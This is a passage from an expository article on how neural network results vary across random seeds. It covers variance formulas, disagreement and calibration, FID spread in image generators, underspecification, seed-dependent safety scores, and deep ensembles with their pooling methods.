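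Suppose that, in a test set of 10,000 pictures, 30% of runs miss each of 1,000 pictures, every run misses another 260, and no run misses the rest. An average run makes 300 + 260 = 560 errors, so the mean accuracy is 94.4%. The 260 pictures add nothing to the variance in the number of errors, because every run misses them. Each of the other 1,000 adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, for a total of 210 if errors on different pictures are independent. The standard deviation is therefore √210 ≈ 14.5 errors, or 0.145 percentage points of accuracy.

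These round numbers are made up, but they are close to the real ones. With the actual error rates from the 64-epoch runs, Jordan's formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Results on individual pairs of pictures also looked independent. In one pair, 36.2% of runs got the first picture right and 60.7% got the second right. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of nearly 50 million pairs, only five differed from the prediction by more than two percentage points.

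The gap between measured and predicted variance gives an estimate of how much the networks really differ in quality, meaning accuracy on unlimited new pictures of the same kind:

real variance = n/(n − 1) · (measured variance − predicted variance)

For the 64-epoch runs, the real standard deviation is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points. Jordan's figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.033. After 4 epochs, the measured standard deviation is 0.56 points and the formula for independent errors predicts only 0.22, so the same calculation gives a real standard deviation of 0.52.

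This estimate needs many runs when the real differences are small. With 20 runs, the measured variance has a standard error of about a third of its own value, enough to notice the large excess after 4 epochs but not the 5% excess after 64. (With few runs, one should also multiply each eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) by r/(r − 1), where r is the number of runs, because estimated error rates make it slightly too small on average.)

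### When runs really differ

Short training and unstable fine-tuning are exceptions to the rule that all runs are about equally good. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a task of recognising paraphrases. For the smaller model, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated real spread was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the spread was real. It is therefore worth training the larger model several times and keeping the run that does best on validation data (labelled examples set aside for making choices). For the smaller model, the 15% of runs that did best on validation data beat the average on test data by only 0.09 points.

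Runs that perform equally well on familiar data can also differ on other kinds of data. Jordan trained 1,000 image networks on ImageNet. The real standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on the usual validation pictures and 0.071 on a newer set meant to resemble them. On a set of sketches it was 0.257, large enough that any 50 runs will typically include two that differ by more than a point. A small spread on the standard test set therefore doesn't guarantee a small spread on unusual inputs. The reason for the larger spread is unknown.

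Training settings also affect how much runs differ. Doubling the best learning rate on CIFAR-10 increased the estimated real variance fivefold but raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, so the spread of test scores alone would barely show the change.

### Disagreement and the error rate

If two networks each get a share ε of the test inputs wrong, their disagreement can be anything from 0 to 2ε, depending on how far their mistakes overlap. In practice it is often close to ε. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, reported this for pairs of models trained on separate datasets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, then found that it nearly holds for two runs on the same data. These are their averages over 100 18-layer networks per row, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures:

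| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement can be measured without labels, so it could be an easy way to estimate the error rate on new data. The estimate is somewhat low when the networks share training data. The error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement in the networks that Jiang and colleagues tested.

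Their explanation requires the runs to be calibrated as a group, which means that among all inputs that a share q of runs assigns to some class, a share q must belong to that class. Take 100 pictures that 70% of runs classify as cats and 30% as dogs. Two runs disagree on such a picture with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If the group is calibrated, 70 of the pictures show cats and 30 show dogs. On the cats, 30% of runs are wrong, and on the dogs, 70% are. The average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, the same as the disagreement. The same argument works for any q, so disagreement equals average error over the whole test set.

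The match between disagreement and error fails without calibration. If all 100 pictures showed cats, the disagreement would still be 42%, but the error would be 30%. If only 50 did, the error would be 50%. The match also holds only on average over many inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal found many individual inputs with more disagreement than error, and many with less.

In fine-tuned language models, the disagreement rate between runs can be far from the error rate. The RoBERTa-large runs in the first section got about 15% of the BoolQ questions wrong but disagreed on only about 5%, so they shared most of their mistakes. Using disagreement to estimate their error rate would have given about a third of the actual figure.

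Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that using disagreement to estimate error is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. They also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and worse again on pictures from another source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if calibration holds, and that they cannot say in advance when it will. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they found that disagreement still roughly equalled error under many changes of style but not all, even for pretrained networks.

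Still, Kirsch and Gal found that test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, even where calibration was poor. Disagreement therefore seems useful for ranking batches of similar data by difficulty. Before using it to estimate an error rate, one should compare disagreement with error on a labelled sample of that data.

Calibration also explains the size of the spread in accuracy when there are two classes. An input that a share q of runs calls positive adds q(1 − q) to the sum in Jordan's variance formula and, on average, 2q(1 − q) to the expected number of errors. The sum is therefore half the number of errors, which gives

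variance of test error ≈ error rate / (2n)

as long as the runs do not really differ in quality. An error rate of 5.6% on 10,000 inputs gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and it fitted closely. It makes a rough estimate possible after a single run. With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower limit on the variance.

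### Image generators

Generated pictures have no correct labels, so researchers usually score image generators with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network called Inception computes features for 50,000 generated pictures and for a set of real ones. FID measures the distance between the two sets of features, so a lower score is better. The score can change if one retrains the generator or draws new pictures from the same generator.

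In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same generator with 25 different seeds and drew ten sets of pictures from each network. The mean FID was 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.438 between training runs and 0.137 between sets of pictures from the same network. The networks therefore differed in FID by more than the choice of pictures can explain, unlike Jordan's fully trained classifiers, which were nearly equal on new data. Drawing more pictures from one network makes its score more precise but provides no information about what another training run would have scored.

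These generators learn to turn random noise into pictures, and their training adds fresh noise to the examples at every step. Dufour and colleagues varied each source of randomness alone. The standard deviation was 0.336 for the training noise, 0.294 for the starting weights and 0.221 for the data order. If the three effects were independent and simply added up, the total would be

√(0.336² + 0.294² + 0.221²) = 0.50

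but with everything varying they measured 0.44. Their explanation is that all three sources act through the same weights, so their effects overlap, and each counts for more alone than it adds to the others. Fixing one source therefore removes less of the spread than its own figure suggests.

The evidence for overlap is weaker here than in the classifiers, where each source alone produced almost the whole spread. With 25 runs, the 95% interval around 0.44 is about 0.34 to 0.61, which includes 0.50. The ranking of the three sources is similarly uncertain.

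The team also trained 24 networks with every seed fixed, so that the runs differed only through rounding when several GPUs worked together. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047. Much of that could come from the random sampling of images used to compute FID. If each network's score averages ten sets of images, as in the main experiment, sampling alone would contribute about 0.04. Rounding produced the full spread in Summers and Dinneen's classifiers but almost none here, so its effect is worth measuring for each new kind of network.

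The spread persisted with larger models and longer training. Across four model sizes and training lengths from 200,000 to 2 million steps, the standard deviation stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the mean FID, with a median of 1.3%. Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive. That threshold is lenient for comparing two single runs, because if each has a standard deviation of 1.3%, their difference has a standard error of 1.8%, and only a gap of at least about 3.6% would be significant at the 5% level. These percentages apply to this family of generators on ImageNet, and other generators may vary more or less.

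### Mistakes in seeding and reporting

A seed may not control every source of randomness in a training program. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) trained a model that answers questions about pictures with seeds 1, 2 and 3. They then discovered that the seed set the starting weights and dropout but not the data loader's shuffling, so all three runs saw the same batches in the same order. They disclose this and explain that the reported standard deviations cover only the starting weights. They expect the true spread to be modestly larger, but they had not rerun the experiment. They trained for a single epoch, and Jordan's results suggest that leaving out a source of randomness matters more when training is short.

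In the Hugging Face training library, which Liu and Wu used, the fix is one line that sets all the random number generators just before training starts. Printing the identifiers of the examples in the first few batches would reveal the same error in other software. The identifiers should differ between two data-order seeds and match when the seed is the same.

Another mistake is to train several networks and report only the best test score. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.23 points if the standard deviation is 0.15. A recipe that gets ten attempts will therefore usually beat an equally good recipe that gets one, and Jordan's split test shows that hardly any of the advantage would carry over to new pictures. Even where runs really differ, as with image generators, the best seed is not evidence for the recipe. Dufour and colleagues trained their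 largest model with about 20 seeds, and the best seed reached the same FID in 1 million steps as the worst did in 2 million, so a comparison of just those two runs could be mistaken for evidence of a method that halves training time.

It is fine to choose a seed on validation data and report the chosen network's test score, as long as the competing recipe gets the same number of attempts. A comparison of the recipes themselves should use the mean over all runs.

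The sampling error of the test set describes how much one network's score might change with a different set of questions. It doesn't cover variation from training, though people quote it as if it did. For a benchmark of the size that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used, the usual error bar is ±3.4 points, but changing the seed moved the score by up to 7.7 points.

Sampling error can also overestimate the spread between runs. The usual formula assumes that every picture is equally likely to be misclassified, and for an error rate of 5.6% on 10,000 pictures it gives a standard deviation of √(0.056 × 0.944 / 10,000) = 0.23 points. The spread in the worked example was 0.145 points, because the networks classified most pictures either correctly in every run or wrongly in every run. A paper should therefore state what varied (the seeds, the test questions or both), how many runs there were, and whether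 its error bars show a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval.

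## Deciding when the spread matters

Few people can afford to train a large model ten times, so researchers often judge a recipe by a single run. Whether one run can stand for the recipe depends on how the runs vary:

- All runs may score about the same. Someone who only wants to know how accurate the recipe is can then use any of them.
- The runs may score about the same but give different answers to individual inputs. One run then gives a good estimate of accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how another run would classify a particular patient.
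- The runs may fall into separate groups, for example because some learn a skill and others don't. One run then shows one possible outcome and gives no hint that there are others.

The same runs can show a different pattern on each test.

### Stable scores, unstable answers

Pythia is a family of public language models with checkpoints from throughout training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run had its own starting weights and data order. At each size, accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent across runs. The paper also fitted a statistical model that divides training into phases according to properties of the weights, such as their overall magnitude. Models of the same size mostly went through the same phases at about the same steps.

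Two of the 50 runs were exceptions. Both trained models with 410 million weights, and in both the training loss suddenly spiked and accuracy fell well below that of the other eight models of that size. Going by these ten runs, a single training run of this model has about a one-in-five chance of going bad, with a 95% interval of 3% to 56%. The weights of the two bad runs left the usual sequence of phases long before their accuracy fell. But the team could predict final accuracy reliably only after 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation.

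The answers to individual questions were much less consistent than the accuracy. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two runs agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, c is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that p is 0.625. Two runs would then give different answers to about 37.5% of the questions, despite having similar accuracy.

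Runs can agree closely even when they perform poorly. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to do better than guessing. The researchers suspect that all the runs were choosing the same wrong answers at that point. A score that is stable across seeds can also be uninformative. On four harder benchmarks, models of every size did no better than guessing, so accuracy had little room to vary between seeds.

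### Why the choice of benchmark matters

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found much larger differences between eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by 3 on BoolQ, and by 1 to 3 on similar benchmarks. They varied by 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, two tests of finding facts in documents. Large differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied. Allen-Zhu concludes that a gap between two model designs means little at this scale unless it exceeds these amounts.

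Much of the apparent conflict with *PolyPythias* could come from the choice of benchmark, since the Pythia team did not use FDA or SWDE. In Allen-Zhu's runs, FDA scores varied too much for one run to be enough, but scores were relatively stable on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, was also relatively stable. Someone who looked only at HellaSwag and perplexity would conclude that one run is enough.

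Both studies used LAMBADA, however, so the benchmarks cannot explain everything. How the runs are summarised also matters. The Pythia team plotted the range of the middle half of the runs, which is about 1.35 standard deviations wide if the scores are normally distributed. The gap between the best and worst of eight runs averages 2.85 standard deviations, so the same spread looks about twice as large. The studies also had different purposes. The largest Pythia model in the experiment has 29 times as many weights as the smallest, and a variation of two points does little to obscure a difference of that kind, though it can easily hide the difference between two designs of the same size.

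Some of the variation in benchmark scores is the test-set noise that Jordan measured in image classifiers. For a model with a 40% error rate on a benchmark of 3,000 yes-or-no questions, the formula in the previous section gives a standard deviation of √(0.4/6,000), or 0.8 points, even if all runs are equally good. The best and worst of eight runs would typically differ by 2.3 points. A variation of 3 points on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that some seeds produce better models, but still a good reason not to compare two designs with one run each.

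### Runs that fall into separate groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy on the 40-digit sums and one with low accuracy.

When runs fall into two clusters, a mean with error bars describes neither. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs reach 90% accuracy and the other 40 reach 5%. The mean is 56%, and its 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 64%, a range that contains none of the runs. The standard deviation of 42 points is large enough to suggest a problem but doesn't identify it. Reporting that 60% of runs succeeded, with an accuracy of 90%, is much more informative. A few runs may not reveal the two clusters, since three runs would all land in the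 same one 28% of the time.

Clusters can also make progress look more sudden than it is. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, whereas the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could see either a jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seed. In a second task, counting, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

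Zhao and colleagues only simulated separate training runs in their experiments on larger language models. They took the pretrained model Qwen2.5, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training the whole model on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mix with the half-billion-weight version. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the score for guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-weight version did so with only 10%.

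"Success" here therefore mainly means learning to answer in the right format. All the runs also started with the same weights in most layers, so the experiment does not show how often clusters would appear if someone pretrained the model from scratch many times. It does show that clusters can appear in a real language model, and that the training loss may not reveal them, since the overall training loss formed a single smooth group. The loss on the MMLU questions was clustered too, so the clusters were not an artefact of marking answers as right or wrong.

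Larger models do not always make the outcome more predictable. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can't swim will bark" should become "Will the dog that can't swim bark?", which requires moving the main auxiliary verb. A model that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most of the 80 six-layer models, each trained with a different seed, scored 100%, but some scored zero. The larger models applied one rule consistently, but which rule they applied still depended on the seed.

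### Behaviour that the training data do not settle

Both rules for forming questions give near-perfect scores on sentences like those in training, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

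One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does 0.7 per day with 2 days. Both fit the early case numbers equally well. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

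1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD

which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

When a problem is underspecified, some runs may behave as intended and others not, whereas some faults in the data affect every run. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the cancers in a set of skin photographs, any well-trained model will probably learn to look for ink. Retraining with another seed would not reveal the mistake, because the new model would look for ink too.

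To look for such differences, D'Amour and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their seeds and checked that they did equally well on ordinary test data. They then put the models through stress tests, each of which checks a particular requirement, such as recognising blurred pictures. The table shows the results for 50 runs of a standard image network and 30 runs of a larger one. The 30 runs all started from the same pretrained weights. Each figure is the mean accuracy, followed by the standard deviation in brackets, in percentage points.

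| Test pictures | Standard network | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For the standard network, the standard deviation was more than 20 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict accuracy on the distorted ones, so choosing the seed with the best ImageNet score would not have solved the problem. On ObjectNet, the standard networks were almost equally accurate, but pairs of them disagreed on 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% on ImageNet, so accuracy alone isn't enough to judge how much networks differ.

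The differences can affect fairness as well as accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each model 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, the models' correlation with human judgements stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The team also correlated each model's associations between gender and occupation with US employment statistics, and the results ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds contributed to the variation.

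A large spread within a small group of test cases is harder to interpret, because small groups produce noisy scores anyway. In one study, the scores of ten models for diagnosing skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would produce. Chance could account for the results in three of the four groups they tested. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests.

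### Safety scores

Language models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning them for another purpose can undo some of this safety training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two models on each of two sets of ordinary instructions, with five seeds for each combination, and scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the scores for a Llama model with a billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 after four epochs, depending on the seed.

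Some of this difference may not come from training. Fraser and colleagues found the widest spread at a temperature of 0.7, where the model chooses its words partly at random, whereas at a temperature of zero only the training seed varied. Even if the five models were equally harmful overall, chance differences on individual requests could give their scores a standard deviation of up to √(0.775 × 0.225 / 440), or 0.02. The best and worst of five would then typically differ by up to 0.05. The observed gap of 0.09 is almost twice that, but it is the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so it is better evidence that a single safety score is unreliable than that some seeds produce a much more harmful model.

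A single run would still have supported the study's main finding, because fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. Smaller effects were less certain. For example, Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

Repeating only the fine-tuning can also miss variation from earlier training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested language models for 32 cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in a question. Three fine-tuning seeds produced only small differences, though slightly larger ones than for factual knowledge. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data between two pretrained models, the pattern of biases depended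 more on the pretrained model than on the data. Agreement between fine-tuning runs is therefore no guarantee that another pretrained model would behave in the same way. (The two pretrained models differed in design and data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the pretraining seed.)

### When the decision concerns one person

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same person, as the medical-image classifiers in the first section did. Lockfisch and colleagues, who trained those classifiers, also tested whether a larger network would help. On breast ultrasound, it raised mean accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy and overall agreement hardly changed, but 5.2% of the images moved between unanimous and disputed. Switching models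 can therefore change which patients receive an arbitrary result even when the averages barely change. Some images were misclassified by all 50 models, so a unanimous diagnosis can still be wrong.

How much the spread matters depends on how people use the prediction. If a hospital treats everyone whose estimated risk is above 50%, a change from 48% to 52% affects whether a patient is treated, but a change from 12% to 18% does not. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, likewise emphasises where the disagreement lies relative to the decision threshold. It also finds that even when many models are similarly accurate, their predictions may largely agree.

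Variation between models may also have little effect when a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. It used two similarly accurate models that differed in their training data rather than their seeds, and they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw a score from one of the two, chosen at random, and a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. But the officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off, so the result does not show that the variation is harmless in a system that accepts or rejects people automatically.

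### A decision rule

1. Write down the claim and the smallest difference that would change it. For a claim about average performance on ordinary test data, one fully trained run is enough if that difference is several times the usual spread between runs on the same benchmark. Otherwise, repeat the training.
2. For a claim about individual answers, train at least a few networks, however stable the average is. Count the disagreements that would change a decision.
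3. If the behaviour matters on unfamiliar inputs, or if the training data do not settle it, test it directly on several runs. Vary the pretraining seed too if that is affordable.
4. Plot every run before calculating a mean. If there are separate groups, report the share of runs in each and their typical scores. Ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.
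5. Before using a particular network, run the stress tests on that network. Good results from other seeds do not show that this one is safe, and if someone retrains it, the new version needs the same tests.

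## Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks

Several runs of the same training recipe show how much its predictions vary, and averaging those predictions reduces the variation. A deep ensemble is a group of networks, called members, that are trained on the same data from different seeds and whose predictions are averaged. Researchers have combined neural networks in this way since at least 1990, but the standard method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which also used the disagreement between members as a measure of uncertainty.

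### The algorithm

For classification, the steps are:

1. Choose the number of members, M. The recommended default is 5.
2. Give each member its own random starting weights and its own data order.
3. Train each member on the whole training set with the usual log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The members don't interact, so they can train at the same time on different machines.
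4. For a new input, average the members' probabilities for each class.

If three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ensemble gives it 0.6.

The loss in step 3 should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Log loss qualifies, but accuracy does not, because a network gets the same credit for a correct answer whether it gave that answer a probability of 51% or 99%.

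For regression, where the target is a number, each network has two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². Its loss for a target y is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted variance, and the first stops the network from making the variance large everywhere. The ensemble's mean μ* is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

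σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' own variances, which represents noise in the outcome, plus the variance of their means, which represents disagreement between members. Suppose three members predict 10, 12 and 14, with variances of 1, 4 and 4. The average variance is 3 and the variance of the means is 8/3, so the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 5.67, or a standard deviation of 2.4. If the networks predicted only means, the ensemble would capture only the disagreement and miss more than half of this variance.

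The original method also included adversarial training as an optional step, which adds copies of the training examples, slightly altered to increase the loss. This helped on some datasets, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

### The original tests

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five small networks with published results for Monte Carlo dropout, which uses one network and keeps dropout on at prediction time. Across ten regression datasets, the ensembles had a lower log loss on eight but a higher root mean squared error on eight. On a dataset of buildings' energy use, the ensemble had a log loss of 1.38 and an error of 2.09, compared with 1.99 and 1.66 for dropout. The researchers attribute the larger errors to the training loss, which depends on the predicted variance as well as the predicted mean. Many of the differences were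 small compared with their error bars.

The results for ImageNet were clearer. One network misclassified 22.2% of the pictures, five together 19.1% and ten together 18.7%. These networks are now old, but the method is still a standard for comparison. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls deep ensembles the gold standard for estimating uncertainty and places them among the methods that need the most computation. A later section examines how reliable the ensembles' uncertainty estimates are.

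### Why averaging helps

Suppose each member's prediction has variance s², and any two members have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

(1/M²) · [M s² + M(M − 1) r s²] = s² (r + (1 − r)/M)

With r = 0.5, five members leave 60% of the variance. However many members one adds, at least 50% remains.

If s² covers both the choice of training set and the choice of seed, the correlation r is the fraction of the variance that comes from the data, because all members share the same training set. In the example in the first section, the data contributed a standard deviation of 0.04 and training 0.03, so r = 0.0016/0.0025 = 0.64. Averaging five members leaves 0.64 + 0.36/5 = 71% of the variance and reduces the total standard deviation from 0.050 to 0.042. The training part alone falls from 0.03 to 0.03/√5 = 0.013, so two such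 ensembles trained on the same data would differ much less than two single networks.

The benefit can also be measured on a single input as the ensemble gain, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. If the target is 10 and two members predict 9 and 13, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The pooled prediction of 11 has a squared error of 1, so the gain is 4. For squared error, the gain always equals the variance of the members' predictions.

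Log loss works in a similar way. If three members give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their losses are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.204, which average 0.607. The pooled probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.511, so the gain is 0.096. The gain cannot be negative because the curve −ln p bends upwards, so its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values.

The gain is relative to the ensemble's average member. The best member here, with a loss of 0.105, did far better than the ensemble, but nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a new input. The guarantee also doesn't extend to accuracy. If there are two classes and three members give the true one probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, two members are right, but the ensemble is wrong because the average probability is only 0.37.

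Averaging removes only errors that the members do not share. If all three members had given the true class 0.2, the pooled probability would also be 0.2, and averaging would not have helped. Pictures that every run gets wrong, as in the worked example for Jordan's formula, will stay wrong. Deep ensembles work because separate runs often learn different functions, not just the same function with the network's units reordered.

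### How many members

Averaging M members reduces the variance, s², by s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/M). Two members therefore give half the reduction that unlimited members would, five give 80% and ten give 90%. The factor 1 − 1/M also applies approximately to the reduction in log loss when the members' predictions are close together. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses it to put ensembles of different sizes on the same scale.

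The old ImageNet results are a good test of the rule. Log loss fell by 0.170 from one member to ten. Under the rule, that should be 90% of the possible gain, so the full gain would be 0.189. The last column uses this full gain to predict the other losses.

| Members | Error | Measured log loss | Predicted log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | (used for the fit) |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.865 |
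| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | (used for the fit) |

If the rule continues to hold, averaging the predictions of an unlimited number of these networks would still give a log loss of 0.770, which is 80% of a single network's loss.

Schulz, Köhler and Lerch (2026), in *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles*, found a similar pattern in forecasts of numerical quantities. They tested ensembles of up to 20 members on twelve datasets. Two members provided almost half of the possible improvement and eight provided about 90%. Beyond that, each additional pair added only 1 or 2 percentage points. They recommend about ten members. The compute needed for training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of members, so five is a reasonable choice when each network needs a lot of compute, and even two are worth using.

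### Averaging probabilities or log probabilities

Averaging the probabilities is called arithmetic pooling. Geometric pooling instead averages their logarithms, exponentiates the results and rescales them to sum to one. If there are only two classes, the members that gave the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have geometric means of (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.545 for the true class and (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7)^(1/3) = 0.304 for the other. Rescaling gives 0.642 and 0.358, so the loss is 0.443, compared with 0.511 for arithmetic pooling.

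Geometric pooling did better here because the members leaned towards the right answer. If the other class had been correct, geometric pooling would have had a loss of 1.028, compared with 0.916 for arithmetic pooling. The arithmetic gain is 0.096 here and would have been 0.276 if the other class had been correct. The geometric gain is 0.164 in both cases, so one can calculate it without labels, which is one reason Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer it as a measure of disagreement.

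Arithmetic and geometric pooling differ most in practice when one member is confident and wrong. With two classes, if three members give the true class 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, the arithmetic pool gives it 0.60 and the geometric pool 0.30. Under geometric pooling, a single member can almost rule out a class by giving it a probability near zero.

The choice between arithmetic and geometric pooling may usually matter little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained two small language models from separate seeds to predict text one byte at a time. The models had an average loss of 1.542 bits per byte, which fell to 1.514 with arithmetic pooling and 1.512 with geometric pooling. Arithmetic pooling is more common for classifiers, but it is easy to use geometric pooling by accident. Many networks output logits, the scores from which a program calculates probabilities, and averaging these before calculating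 the probabilities is geometric pooling. It is worth trying both methods on validation data and reporting which one was used.

### Averaging densities or quantiles

A forecast of a number, such as tomorrow's wind speed, is often a probability distribution, and there are two common ways to average these distributions. For example, two members might both predict a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, one centred on 7 and the other on 10.

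Averaging the densities (the heights of the two curves at each point) gives a curve with two humps. Its mean is 8.5 and its variance is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, so its standard deviation is 1.8. The variance formula in the regression algorithm gives the same variance, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the two humps with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

Averaging the quantiles means averaging the two medians, the two 90th percentiles, and so on. For Gaussians, this is the same as averaging the means and the standard deviations. The result is one Gaussian centred on 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1, which is no wider than the members, however far apart their means are.

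The better choice depends on whether the members are overconfident. If each member's predicted spread already matches its errors, averaging densities makes the forecast too wide, because the average is usually more accurate than the members and needs a narrower distribution. If the members' distributions are too narrow, as often happens when networks overfit a small dataset, the extra width can correct them.

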